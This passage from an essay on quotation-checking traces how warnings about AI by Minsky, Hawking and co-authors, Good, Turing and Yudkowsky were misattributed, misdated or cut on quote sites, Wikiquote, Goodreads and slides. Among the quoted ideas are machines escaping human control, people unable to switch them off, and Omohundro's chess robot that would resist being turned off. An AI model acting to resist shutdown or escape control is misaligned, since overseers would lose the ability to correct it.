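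The resemblance makes it more likely that Minsky told Darrach something similar. It doesn't establish the wording, because a reporter who wanted to invent a plausible Minsky quotation could have read the published 1966 article.

On this evidence, Minsky probably did tell Darrach that machines might educate themselves very quickly and slip out of human control. "Three to eight years" is the least trustworthy part. It may be an invention, or it may be a guess about some narrower goal that Darrach attached to the whole list, from Shakespeare to fist fights. Because the forecast is disputed, a writer who uses it should say that Darrach reported it in *Life* and that Minsky denied it. AIWS's *This week in The History of AI*, a short online item, says that Minsky "was quoted in Life magazine" and names Darrach as the interviewer, so a reader knows whose account to question, but it leaves out Minsky's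 denial.

### Why the forecast has a warning and the "pets" line does not

Muehlhauser flags the forecast as doubtful and gives his reasons at length. The "pets" line is usually quoted without any such note. Wikiquote's *Marvin Minsky*, in a copy from 2024, lists it under "Quotes" and cites *Life*, the date and page 68. The page also has an "Attributed" section, containing two other remarks, where the editors could have put a doubtful quotation. They mention neither Darrach nor the dispute. The citation is correct, and a reader who looks up page 68 will find the words there, which makes the entry more convincing than it should be.

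Part of the explanation is that the surviving reports of Minsky's denial are mostly about the forecast. Crevier quotes the forecast, and the "made up" comment refers to it. McCorduck says only that Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural, without saying which. Anyone who searches for a denial of the "pets" line may well find none and take that as a sign that the line is genuine. Minsky's letter would be the most useful document to find, because it could show what he rejected at the time and what he did not dispute.

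The forecast also has a deadline that has passed. People who study failed predictions therefore have a reason to check in the original whether Minsky really said it, and people who want to defend early AI research have a reason to hope that he didn't. The "pets" line has an "if", a "might" and no date, so it can't be proved wrong and nobody is embarrassed by it. Writers who want either an early warning from a founder of the field or a way to make the founders look silly would like it to be real.

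None of this shows whether Minsky said it. The "pets" line comes from the same reporter and article as the forecast. Raphael's complaint was about the direct quotations in general, so this line is disputed too, as are the remarks about the Pentagon and about meat. The warning fits what Minsky wrote about control in 1966, while the forecast's timetable clashes with what he wrote in 1967. That is a reason to think the worry was his, but it doesn't verify that he made the joke about pets.

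The line has been easy to rework without the reporter's name or a note of the dispute attached. A 2001 *American Heritage* column, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Minsky's 1967 prediction and says he was "cocky enough to add" another: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The column gives no source. Minsky may have said this on another occasion, but merging the two *Life* remarks from memory, one with a date and one about pets, would produce a very similar line.

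If the sentence comes from *Life*, it fails almost every part of the restoration test. In Darrach's account, Minsky says that people might lose control, and that becoming pets would then be the lucky outcome. In *American Heritage*, the loss of control is certain and due within a decade, and the lucky outcome is missing. The hedged warning has become a boast, and its date has changed from 1970 to 1967. The magazine's website now dates the column March 2025, so a reader could easily mistake the wording for a recent historian's considered version. At least one quote site keeps Darrach's wording but joins the forecast and the passages about pets and the Pentagon into one long statement.

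### A brain made of meat

The remark about meat has changed the most from Darrach's wording. The IEEE Computer Society's biography prints it as "The brain happens to be a meat machine", under the heading "Quotations", without a source. *Machinery of the Mind*, which describes a 1984 convention of AI researchers, says that Minsky "once" called the brain a "meat machine". Willard McCarty (2003), in *source of a Minsky-ism?*, asked an academic mailing list where Minsky had called the brain a modelling machine. He told members not to bother with the more famous line, which he gave as "the brain is a machine made of meat".

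Minsky may have liked the joke and told it in different words for years. In that case several of these versions could be accurate, and together they would make Darrach's more believable. Or people may have half-remembered Darrach's article in *Life*. "Happens to be" appears in both the article and the biography, which suggests a shared origin, but Minsky could also have repeated his own phrasing. The book and the mailing-list query are both later than the article, and the biography gives no date for its version. A version from before November 1970 would be much stronger evidence than another later one, because nobody could have taken it from Darrach.

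The later versions also omit Darrach's report that he stared at Minsky after the remark and saw him smiling.

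## Wrong speaker, wrong work, wrong date

People stopped naming Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who wrote down the Minsky quotations, because readers cared about Minsky, not about Darrach. Authors can similarly lose credit for their own sentences if someone more famous has signed the same article.

Stephen Hawking often gets sole credit for the sentence "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history." It comes from an opinion article that he published in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking endorsed the sentence by signing the article, but naming him as its only author is a misattribution.

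Leaving out the other names also weakens the quotation as testimony. Hawking worked on gravity, so a sceptic can fairly ask why his opinion of AI should count. Russell had spent his career in AI, but a reader who sees only Hawking's name doesn't learn that an AI researcher also signed the warning.

### Two versions of one article

The Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* on 19 April 2014, as the film *Transcendence* opened. A blogger who reposted part of it three days later listed all four authors, with Hawking first and Russell third, but began by singling out Hawking, remarking that he does not often co-write an opinion piece.

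The *Independent*, a British newspaper, ran the article on 1 May 2014 as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, with a byline for Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. The headline begins with Hawking's name alone, followed by a sentence in quotation marks that ends "are we taking AI seriously enough?" That sentence is not in the article. The photo caption also mentions only Hawking. Below the headline, the newspaper attributes the argument to "a group of leading scientists", and it prints a short biography of each author at the foot of the page.

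A careful reader could therefore find all four names. Anyone who saw only the headline would think that Hawking had written the piece and that the words in quotation marks were his. An editor may have written them as a summary, or Hawking may have supplied them separately. Without a record of either, the headline's quotation is unsourced and therefore less reliable than the famous sentence below it.

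The two versions also differ slightly in wording. In the Huffington Post, dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", while in the *Independent* it could be the worst "in history". In a joke near the end, aliens send a "text message" in one version and a "message" in the other. Someone who checked an accurate quotation from the *Independent* against only the Huffington Post version might wrongly conclude that it had been altered. The "biggest event" sentence is the same in both.

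### How three authors disappear

BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, an item on a bioethics news site, drops Hawking's co-authors within a few lines. It first says that Hawking "co-authored" the article, without naming the others. The next sentence reports what "Hawking claims", and soon afterwards the item refers to "Hawking's article". Anyone who copies from the later lines will attribute the article to Hawking alone. None of these steps looks like a serious error, since a writer who has mentioned co-authorship once will naturally want a shorter way to refer to the article.

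The technology site io9 named only Hawking in its headline and began with "the world's most famous physicist", then named the other three in the third paragraph. The report as a whole is accurate, but people who share or remember only the headline leave out the other three.

The conference organisation TED went further on its ideas site, where it attributes the quotation to Hawking and cites the *Independent*. It spells out "AI" and puts a full stop after "it might also be the last". In the article the sentence continues, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The cut fails the restoration test because the authors were saying that people could prevent the bad outcome, and TED's readers see only that it is possible. Readers can correct both the wording and the attribution from the newspaper page that TED cites.

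Russell, who co-wrote the article, gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, a series of talks broadcast by the BBC. The first was titled "The Biggest Event in Human History". The BBC's announcement, *Reith Lectures 2021* (2021), quoted the sentence from the article but credited it only to his co-author Hawking, as something Hawking "said in 2014".

Not everyone credited Hawking alone. Deseret News, an American newspaper, named all four authors and credited its quotations to "the scientists" or "the researchers", which is accurate and barely longer than "Hawking". MIT News described the Huffington Post article as co-authored by Tegmark and named no other author. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced a lecture by Russell, it attributed the thought about the biggest event in human history to him, although Hawking worked at the same university.

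The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more than their share of the credit for joint work. The coverage of the 2014 article broadly fits, but eminence is only part of the explanation. Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize and Hawking had not, yet Wilczek is the author these writers mention least. MIT News even left him out and named his less decorated colleague. Writers seem to choose the name their own readers will recognise or care about, which is Hawking for a general audience and Russell for people attending a lecture by Russell. Because the general audience is far larger, most readers see the version with Hawking's name.

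### Who wrote the sentence

Any co-author of a joint article could have drafted a given line, but Russell claims this one in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says he tried it out in November 2013 in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, before an audience of mostly retired people without a scientific background. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens visit, or people build superintelligent AI. He argued for superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and, if these are possible at all, live forever and travel faster than light.

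Russell then asked the audience to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and compared the panic this would cause with the mild response to AI. He says he summed up by calling success the biggest event in history "and perhaps the last event in human history". According to the book, the 2014 article included "the sentence from my Dulwich talk".

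The article supports Russell to some extent, since it also contains a message from aliens who will arrive in a few decades, so two ideas from the talk reappear in print five months later. But the account of what he said in Dulwich comes from his own book, published almost six years later, and later memory is the weakest kind of record. The article also attaches a condition to the "last" event, that people fail to learn how to avoid the risks. By Russell's account, the line in the talk had no such condition. Russell or one of the others may have added it.

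The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview with Tegmark from around that time, also gives some evidence of his role. It says he had "recently rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to warn about machines overtaking people. If that refers to the article, he was the organiser. Organisers often write the first draft, but the magazine doesn't say that he did.

Russell was thus probably the source of the idea and Tegmark the organiser, but it is not known who drafted the article. Neither account attributes the sentence to Hawking. A recording or notes from Dulwich would be a primary source for the earlier version and could settle Russell's claim. Without one, it is safest to credit the printed sentence to all four authors and date it to 2014.

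Russell's account also reveals an error in BBC Radio 4's *The Biggest Event in Human History*, the description of his broadcast lecture. It says that he will explain what led him, "alongside" Hawking, to make the statement, but it then quotes the words of the Dulwich talk, including the three dots that Russell's book has in the middle. If the book is right, Russell said those words months before the article, and Hawking had no part in them. In that case, the description does not correct the earlier announcement, which credited Hawking alone with a joint sentence. Neither the description nor the announcement mentions Tegmark or Wilczek.

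### When a famous person repeats the line

Hawking later said something very similar on his own, in a 2016 speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. According to the text of the speech, *LCFI Launch*, he said that success in creating AI "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation", and that it could also be the last, with the same condition about avoiding the risks. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes him in the same words.

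A writer who credits those words to Hawking in 2016 is accurate, even though Hawking was restating a sentence from an article with four authors. The writer claims only that Hawking said them on that occasion. The speech is a better source than the article for Hawking's own views, because in it he spoke only for himself.

The attribution is wrong if a writer cites the speech as evidence that Hawking came up with the idea, or confuses its wording with that of the 2014 article. The article says success "would" be the biggest event, while the speech says it "could" be. A slide that quotes the article but gives the date of the speech makes Hawking sound more certain than he was that day.

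The same distinction applies when someone puts I. J. Good's idea of a last invention into new words. A writer can credit the wording to the speaker and the idea to Good in one sentence. When a quotation has only a name under it, readers tend to assume that the speaker also came up with the idea.

Misattributions are harder to correct when the credited speaker has said something similar elsewhere. Someone who objects that Hawking only co-wrote the "biggest event" sentence will soon find a genuine speech in which he says nearly the same thing, and may conclude that the objection was wrong.

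### Einstein and the stupid computer

Hawking had at least signed the article, but Albert Einstein has no known connection with the saying "Computers are incredibly fast, accurate, and stupid; humans are incredibly slow, inaccurate, and smart." In Techdirt's *Misquoting Einstein Is Fast And Stupid, But Not Accurate*, the security researcher Tarah Wheeler describes trying to find its source because she wanted to use the line in a research paper and her reference software needed a title and a date.

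Tens of thousands of web pages credited Einstein, but none that she found cited a work by him. She learned that a NASA display at a computing conference in 2006 had also credited him, and that people who checked it afterwards could not find the real author. Ben Shoemate, a web developer, had looked into the question in 2008 but found only an image of page 691 of a publication by the Instrument Society of America, an engineering body.

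Wheeler was in Oxford during a pandemic lockdown, so she asked a librarian to request the pages around it from another library. The request form required an author and a title, which she was trying to find. The librarian eventually emailed a library on the American west coast to ask whether someone could check the volume. A few weeks later Wheeler received a paper from the society's 1969 proceedings by H. D. Couture and Marion Keyes, two men with industrial engineering backgrounds. She published a corrected image of the quotation with their names on it.

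Readers replied in the comments that the line was older still. They said that editors at Wikiquote, a collaborative collection of quotations, had already traced it in 2012 to a 1961 article by someone named Pfeiffer in the business magazine *Fortune*, and that Couture had been paraphrasing it. One reader said that finding this had taken about thirty seconds. If the comments are right, Wheeler did far more work than most people would and still credited the wrong authors, because she stopped when she had found a real document with names on it.

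Einstein died in 1955, six years before the earlier of these two dates. He could still have said it, since Pfeiffer may have been repeating an older remark. But anyone who credits Einstein needs a record from his lifetime, and the people who have searched report finding none. "Misattributed" is the right label for the wording in Couture and Keyes's paper, and their claim to have been first is now in doubt.

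The published tracing doesn't show how Einstein's name became attached. The line was in print without his name in 1969 and had it by 2006, and Wheeler's account doesn't explain what happened in between. Famous people do attract stray quotations, and one of Wheeler's readers listed Mark Twain, Oscar Wilde and Yogi Berra as other usual recipients. But that doesn't explain who made the change or whether it was a guess, a joke or a copying mistake. With the 2014 article, by contrast, a reader can see where the co-authors were dropped, between one sentence and the next.

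### The year of Good's "explosion"

Fame affects dates too, because people give the year of the version they know. The four authors' 2014 article says that Good "realised in 1965" that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, but Good had published the idea by 1959.

It appears in an IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. He said the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it would be important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

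So Good's concern about control is also older than the "docile" machine in his best-known sentence. A reader could miss this because Muehlhauser, who was studying predictions about dates, ends his extract from the 1959 report just before the lines about Utopia and extermination. His extract includes a cost of $100 million for the first machine, which the other online extract leaves out. One extract also says the machine goes to work "on designing" its successor, while the other omits "on". At least one of them must be wrong, and a reader would have to check the report itself to find out which.

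Good returned to the subject in 1962. He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, which would bring "an explosive development in science".

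The earlier statements show how his timetable moved. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would be built within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978 for the whole sequence and put the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. Quoting only the 1965 paper makes him seem a cautious forecaster, when he had been bolder a few years before.

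A wrong year does the most damage to claims about who was first. If a historian dates Good's idea to 1965, anyone who published the same thought in 1961 or 1963 will seem to have preceded him, though he wrote first. The error also changes the gap between Good and earlier writers. Ulam's article about his conversation with von Neumann, which contains the phrase "essential singularity", came out in 1958, so Good's first known statement, in 1959, followed it by one year rather than seven. The shorter gap doesn't show that Good had read Ulam, but it is a reason to check whether he had.

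The 1965 date may still be right for the exact phrase "intelligence explosion". Neither the 1959 passage nor the 1962 passage contains it. The first has "explosion" by itself, in quotation marks, and the second has "explosive". A writer can therefore date the idea to 1959 or earlier and the phrase to the 1965 paper, as long as both dates remain open to correction.

Quotations can also be dated too early. HIFA's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a health-information forum, gives 1936 as the date of a remark that Turing made in 1951, and joins it to Russell's definition of intelligence inside the same quotation marks. If the date were right, Turing would have warned about machines taking control more than twenty years before Good.

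An earliest known appearance is always provisional. A 1961 magazine apparently replaced Wheeler's 1969 paper as the earliest known source, and a recording from Dulwich could move the "biggest event" line from 2014 to 2013. In *Computer Says Go*, a review of Russell's book, Naughton quotes Good and says that questions about superintelligent machines go back "at least to 1965". That is the usual year, but "at least" keeps his sentence true now that the 1959 report is known. A writer can likewise date Good's intelligence explosion "by 1959", which will stay true even if someone finds an earlier paper.

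## Quote sites, Wikiquote, popular books and talk slides

People who want a quotation about the dangers of AI are more likely to take one from a website, a popular book or another speaker's slides than from a primary source such as a 1959 IBM report. Someone else has then already chosen the words and decided how much of the reference to keep. Websites, books and slides lose different things, so where a quotation turned up is often a good clue to what is wrong with it.

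### How quote sites lose the source

The quote site Quotewise invites visitors to add to its collection with the question "Know a quote that's missing?" Many of its entries give the quotation, the speaker's name and a short biography but no work, date or page, so a reader who doubts the quotation has no source to look up.

Quotewise has at least seven entries for one sentence that it credits to Alan Turing, about people nobody expects anything of who do things nobody can imagine. The entry *Sometimes it's the very people who no one imagines anything of* adds "very". Another has "can imagine" where the rest have "imagines", and some of the others differ only by a comma or a full stop. The seven entries show only that nobody compared them with an original, so their number doesn't support the attribution.

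The sentence that people credit to Turing appears in *The Imitation Game*, a 2014 film about him. According to *Sometimes it is the People Paid to Imagine Stuff*, a blog post about the line, the biographers Andrew Hodges and Dermot Turing do not recognise it from any primary source. In the film, Turing's schoolfriend Christopher Morcom is the first to say it, and he says it to Turing.

Dermot Turing (2019), in *fake quotes*, also searched his uncle's broadcasts, published papers and unpublished speeches for another popular line, "Those who can imagine anything can create the impossible". He did not find it and concluded that Alan Turing never said it, but Quotewise's *Those who can imagine anything, can create the impossible* credits it to him. Strictly, the line is "unsourced", because a letter or a friend's diary could still contain it. But the search covered most of the places where a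 public remark by Alan Turing would survive, so a writer has no good reason to attribute the line to him.

Dermot Turing's example of a genuine quotation is the closing thought of the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that "we can see only a short distance ahead". The University of St Andrews' quotations page *Alan Turing* has "can only see", so at least one of the two misquotes the paper. The difference doesn't change the meaning, but it shows how easily a small error gets past someone who is looking for false quotations.

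A quotation can lose its reference as it passes from one site to another. Quotewise acknowledges Wikiquote as the source of its biography of Turing, and its biography of Minsky is word for word the one on Wikiquote. Quotewise's Minsky page also includes a passage in which he recalls his "naive idea" that a big enough network might learn to imagine things. Wikiquote's *Marvin Minsky* has the same passage and cites Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile of him in *The New Yorker*. Quotewise gives no reference, so its readers don't have the article title that would let them check the passage in minutes.

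Sometimes an entry still has scraps of the text it came from. Quotewise's entry for "A computer would deserve to be called intelligent" contains Turing's name twice, once after the line and again where the site adds the speaker. Somebody probably pasted the sentence from another page with the name attached. The University of St Andrews also prints this line without a source, directly above others that have one, so its page is no more help than Quotewise's in finding where Turing said it.

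Notable Quotes does better, since it usually adds a title and sometimes a date. It doesn't normally give a page, and some of its references are misleading. For example, it cites Turing's joke about ladies taking their computers for walks in the park to *Time* magazine of 29 March 1999. The joke may have appeared there, but Turing died in 1954, and a speaker who copies the reference onto a slide could easily misdate the quote to 1999.

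Other errors appear in Notable Quotes' *quotations about artificial intelligence*. It credits a passage from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* to Stuart Russell alone, although Peter Norvig co-wrote the book. The same page attributes a passage about AIs that "slipped into existence" to Dan Simmons and names *The Rise of Endymion*, without mentioning that it is a novel. A reader who doesn't recognise the title may mistake a fictional narrator's account of the past for Simmons's own view of AI.

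Some collections are careful. WIST's *Quotations about artificial intelligence* records when an entry was added and last updated, and can include a link to the source. The Turing Archive's *Turing Quotes*, from King's College, Cambridge, can identify the document and even the image in which a line appears, so readers can go to the page itself and easily catch the archive's copying errors.

### A Minsky quotation made from three passages

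The most elaborate of these entries is a long statement by Marvin Minsky on Quotewise. It uses two ellipses and one pair of square brackets to join the three-to-eight-year forecast, the "pets" passage and his complaint about the Pentagon, in that order. All three come from Brad Darrach's disputed 1970 article in *Life*, but the entry mentions neither the reporter nor the magazine.

| Place in the entry | What Darrach's article has there |
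|---|---|
| First ellipsis, between the forecast and the "pets" passage | Most of the article, including other researchers' doubts about the timetable, the benefits Minsky expected, his reasons why people could not simply switch the machines off, and the need to solve the problem of control first |
| Second ellipsis, between the "pets" passage and the Pentagon | Darrach's questions about whether evolution in circuits has replaced evolution in living tissue, Minsky's remark about meat, and Darrach's opinion of AI researchers |
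| "[people in the Pentagon]" | The single word "them" |

The bracketed explanation of "them" is the best part of the entry. It is correct, because Darrach had just asked about "the people in the Pentagon", but it makes the whole quotation look carefully edited. The compiler also removed "says Minsky" from the middle of two sentences without marking the cuts. That is normal when the name appears elsewhere, but here it removes the last sign that someone other than Minsky was telling the story.

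The second cut removes the question that prompted Minsky's complaint but does little harm to his meaning. The first cut changes the argument. In the composite, a machine reaches genius level, its powers become "incalculable", and in the next sentence the computers have control. A reader will naturally conclude that Minsky expected people to lose control within a decade or so because the machine had become too clever for them.

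The text between the two passages in the article gives other reasons. Minsky says of computers that design better computers, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control". Darrach asks why people couldn't just unplug the thing. Minsky answers that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is "like cutting off its food supply". He adds that the Russians are only about three years behind and would have the Americans at their mercy. People might be unable to take back control because they depended on the machines and feared a rival, even if they still knew how to switch the machines off.

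The composite's explanation is partly consistent with Minsky's view. He also warns, in the part the compiler removed, that "man's limited mind" may not be able to control such intelligences. But a reader of the composite sees only that explanation, attached to a date, and doesn't learn that Minsky expected some benefits. He told Darrach that the machine had dehumanised man "but it could rehumanize him", and Darrach explained that automation could free billions of people from routine work.

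An ellipsis marks an omission but doesn't show its length, which can be anything from a few words to nearly a whole magazine article. A writer who wanted all three Minsky remarks could have quoted each one separately, with a few linking words such as "later in the article, Minsky warned". That would take one extra line and would keep readers from applying the forecast's date to the warning.

The punctuation suggests that the compiler did not work directly from the magazine. The entry opens with a single quotation mark that never closes. The apostrophe is straight in "we're" but curly in "don't", which could mean that the passages came from different texts, though software can also change apostrophes, so this is only a hint. Either way, the entry is altered because it joins passages, and disputed for the same reasons as the article's other Minsky quotations.

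Another online list, also called *Marvin Minsky*, keeps only the sentence "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." The shorter version is no less accurate, but it leaves out the remark that people might survive, so Minsky's warning looks a little bleaker than it did in *Life*.

### Wikiquote's rules

Wikiquote's volunteer editors can add, move and correct entries without waiting for a site owner. Its stated aims are to cite where a quotation first appeared, if possible, and to document mistaken attributions and try to find out what caused them. Most quote sites don't attempt any of this.

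Wikiquote's quotability guideline lets an editor verify a quotation by citing the speaker's own work or a reputable, independent secondary source, such as a newspaper report from the time or an eyewitness account. A published book of quotations counts as good evidence that a line is famous, but not as sufficient evidence of who said it. A website that gives only a line and a name is weaker evidence still. By that standard, the seven Quotewise entries for the film line do not corroborate one another.

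The quality of the evidence decides where a line goes:

- "Quotes" is for lines with a reference to an original speech, book, interview, film or other work.
- "Attributed" is for lines that have no reference to an original work but appear in a reputable secondary source.
- "Misattributed" is for lines that people widely associate with the speaker but that come from someone else.
- The discussion page, often called the talk page, is for popular attributions with neither kind of source.

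Because of the last rule, someone who doesn't find a line on a speaker's main page may wrongly assume that no editor has considered it. The talk page may have a long argument about it, with links to earlier appearances. A look at Wikiquote might have spared Tarah Wheeler much of her search for the source of the line about stupid computers.

Wikiquote's FAQ advises editors who find a false attribution to move it to "Misattributed" and add what is known about it, not to delete it. Wikiquote's policies and guidelines similarly recommend including "misquoted" lines to clear up common misunderstandings. This is sensible, because a reader who searches for a false line and finds nothing learns very little. But it also means that a false quotation can appear on the speaker's own page, and anyone who copies it without reading the heading above it will spread the mistake.

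Under the guideline, editors also presume that a remark less than ten years old isn't yet worth including, although they can make exceptions for famous speakers and widely reported remarks. In October 2026, that presumption covers everything said since October 2016, including Geoffrey Hinton's recent warnings. Wikiquote should therefore be more useful for Turing, Good and Minsky than for people newspapers quote about AI now. Checkers also need Wikiquote less for recent remarks, because there is often a recording.

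### What a page number proves

Under these rules, it is debatable whether the "pets" passage belongs under "Quotes" on Wikiquote's *Marvin Minsky* page. An original interview belongs there, but a line sourced to a newspaper report, which is a secondary source, belongs under "Attributed". Darrach's article is somewhere between the two because he interviewed Minsky but published a story with selected remarks, not a transcript.

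One of the two entries in the page's "Attributed" section is a joke about *Perceptrons*, the book that Minsky wrote with Seymour Papert. Minsky compared it to the *Necronomicon*, the imaginary book of magic in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, as "often cited but never read". The page cites a 1997 paper by the philosopher Istvan Berkeley, whose source is a personal communication from Minsky in 1994. Berkeley, like Darrach, was reporting what Minsky had told him. If Berkeley's report belongs only under "Attributed", it is hard to see why Darrach's should rank higher, especially since Minsky and others publicly challenged Darrach's article.

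The reference to page 68 of *Life* proves that the magazine had printed the passage by 20 November 1970. No reference to that page, however exact, can prove that Darrach quoted Minsky correctly, because the page only records what Darrach wrote.

Other references on the Minsky page look equally scholarly but vary in how much they help a reader check the quotation. For a remark about correcting people's work, the editors cite the course, the lecture and the position in the video to the second, so anyone can listen to Minsky say it. For another, that you don't understand anything until you learn it more than one way, they cite page 101 of a 2005 book by Rebecca Herold on training people in information security. Herold is quoting Minsky there, so the reader still has to find the original. A third line, about robots inheriting the earth as "our children", has no reference in this copy.

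The same limit applies to a well-known remark by Turing on the University of St Andrews page. He was supposedly overheard in the Bell Labs cafeteria in New York in 1943 saying that he wanted to build only "a mediocre brain", like that of the president of a telephone company. The page gives a proper reference to p. 251 of Hodges' biography, but the biography came out in 1983, forty years after the remark, so only Hodges' own source could trace it back to 1943.

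The guideline lists no heading for quotations that appeared in a contemporary source but that the speaker denied. Some Wikiquote pages do have a "Disputed" section, and Darrach's Minsky quotations would fit there. An editor could instead add a sentence under the "pets" passage naming Darrach and mentioning the challenges to his article, so that readers would know how far to trust the page citation.

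A correction on Wikiquote won't reach every reader, because other sites host copies of its pages. If an editor moved the "pets" passage on Wikiquote, the 2024 copy of the Minsky page would still have it under "Quotes". A checker who finds a Wikiquote entry through a search engine should therefore make sure that it is on Wikiquote itself, and then read the current talk page.

### Yudkowsky's sentence in Barrat's book

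A popular book can quote a sentence accurately and still lead others to credit it to the wrong author. In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, wrote that an AI does not hate you or love you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He meant that a machine could destroy people without hostility, because it had another use for the material. James Barrat quoted the sentence in *Our Final Invention* in 2013.

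Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* lists passages from Barrat's book, with the book's title under each one. It includes Yudkowsky's sentence, followed by his name and his job at MIRI, all inside the same quotation marks. The layout suggests that Barrat used the sentence as an epigraph, a quotation at the start of a chapter, where authors often give a name without a full reference. Someone then copied the whole epigraph, and the site labelled it in the same way as Barrat's own prose.

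The wording did not change between the chapter and the website, and Yudkowsky's name is still there. But his name now comes at the end of the quotation, where people are most likely to cut, so anyone who shortens the entry to the famous sentence will be left with the title of Barrat's book as the only reference. Yudkowsky's job title can also mislead, because it includes the institute's present name. The institute took that name in 2013, so a reader who used it to date the sentence would be about five years late.

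The same Goodreads page treats Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who predicted the end of the human era, like the comedian Woody Allen. One of Vinge's two entries gives the title and year of his 1993 essay, so a reader can find the original. The other gives only his name and professions. The difference probably comes from Barrat, since someone copying a line for Goodreads is unlikely to look up a missing title.

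In other cases, even the original speaker's name is missing. According to one entry, a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless people design it very carefully. Nothing in the entry suggests that anyone but Barrat wrote it. But a later passage on the page discusses "Omohundro's chess-playing robot", which points to Steve Omohundro, a researcher whose work on AI drives Barrat describes at length. Checkers who find an unattributed passage in a list like this should read the other entries before crediting the book's author.

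Lost formatting causes some of these mistakes. Printed books usually indent a long quotation, so readers can see which words aren't the author's. On Goodreads, Barrat's introduction to I. J. Good and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine run together inside one pair of quotation marks. Another entry on the page ends with a stray "On", as if a reader highlighting a passage on a screen had caught the start of the next sentence. If Goodreads users make entries that way, they are selecting text by its position on the page rather than by who wrote it.

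Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* page also includes Good's definition, under Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The site therefore lists the same words from the 1960s under two twenty-first-century books. Readers who don't already know the passage may reasonably think that Bostrom wrote it.

A quote site gives the better reference for this sentence of Yudkowsky's. Notable Quotes credits it to him and names the chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". But the site attributes another of his lines, about an AI that runs on a faster timescale than people, only to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book in which the chapter appeared. Because that book has many contributors, readers have to look through its table of contents before searching for the line, and some could mistake the book's editors for its authors.

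Popular books also contain summaries that readers may turn into direct quotations. Barrat writes that John McCarthy claimed in 1956 that "the whole problem of AGI" could be solved in six months. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) did not become common until decades later, so this can't be McCarthy's wording, and any quotation that attributes it to him in 1956 must come from a later summary.

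A mistake in a printed book is slow to correct, because the publisher has to issue a new edition and the old copies stay in use. A legitimately shortened quotation can also spread without the full version. Barrat's book has both a shortened and a full version of Good's "last invention" sentence, but the Goodreads entry has only the shortened one.

A course page at Roanoke College also has the cut version, and credits it to Good's paper "from" Barrat's book. This is an honest reference, because students can see that whoever made the page was using Barrat. The page then quotes Barrat's remark that "the machine will have to tell us itself" how to control it. So students get a version of Good's condition in Barrat's slightly stronger words, even though Good's own words are in the same book.

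### Slides and the lists behind them

A slide has to be readable from the back of a room, so speakers cut references before they cut the quotation. This may not matter while the speaker is present. A lecturer can show Ilona Varga's warning with only her name, and say aloud that she gave it to a parliamentary committee and was discussing a system without an override. When the lecturer posts the slides online, they don't include those explanations. A colleague who borrows the slide the next year knows only what is printed on it, and may in good faith tell a new audience that Varga was talking about all advanced AI.

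Slides from a lecture on the Turing test at Texas A&M University show the usual imbalance between how scholarship and quotations are cited. The lecturer gives a name and year, "S. Sterrett (2000)", for material adapted from a scholar. Another source, the seventeenth-century French philosopher Géraud de Cordemoy, is quoted asking how he can be certain that other people are not "simple automatons". The slide gives his name and the years of his birth and death, but not the work the quotation comes from, and its only link for him goes to Wikipedia's front page. It also doesn't say who translated the quotation into English.

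The quotation may be accurate, but a student who wants to check it has to find the book it came from, locate the French, and decide whether the translation is fair. The lecturer could have saved the student that work by putting a title and page number in small type on the slide or in the notes under it.

Ready-made lists are a convenient source of quotations for speakers. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) is a good one to borrow from because it gives an author and a year for each idea and marks its cuts. For example, it quotes Turing in 1951 as saying that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage", and ellipses before and after the passage show that text was left out. A speaker who copies the line should keep the ellipses or, better, check Turing's original.

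The risk of distortion lies in the summaries above the quotations. Muehlhauser describes Good's 1959 idea as a mechanism for a rapid transition to "dangerous machine takeover", but Good's report also allowed for a Utopia. Muehlhauser's emphasis is understandable because he was compiling a history of ideas about risk. However, the quotation is too long for a slide. If a speaker uses only the summary and attributes it to Good, the audience won't learn of Good's hopes for the machine.

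A campaign group can be a more accurate source than a neutral collection. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and a preview copy of its quotation page quotes Good with his condition about control. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, puts a full stop after "make" and omits the condition. PauseAI had an obvious reason to keep the warning, while a general collector may have wanted only the memorable part. A source's motive is useful to know, but a checker can't tell from it which words are missing.

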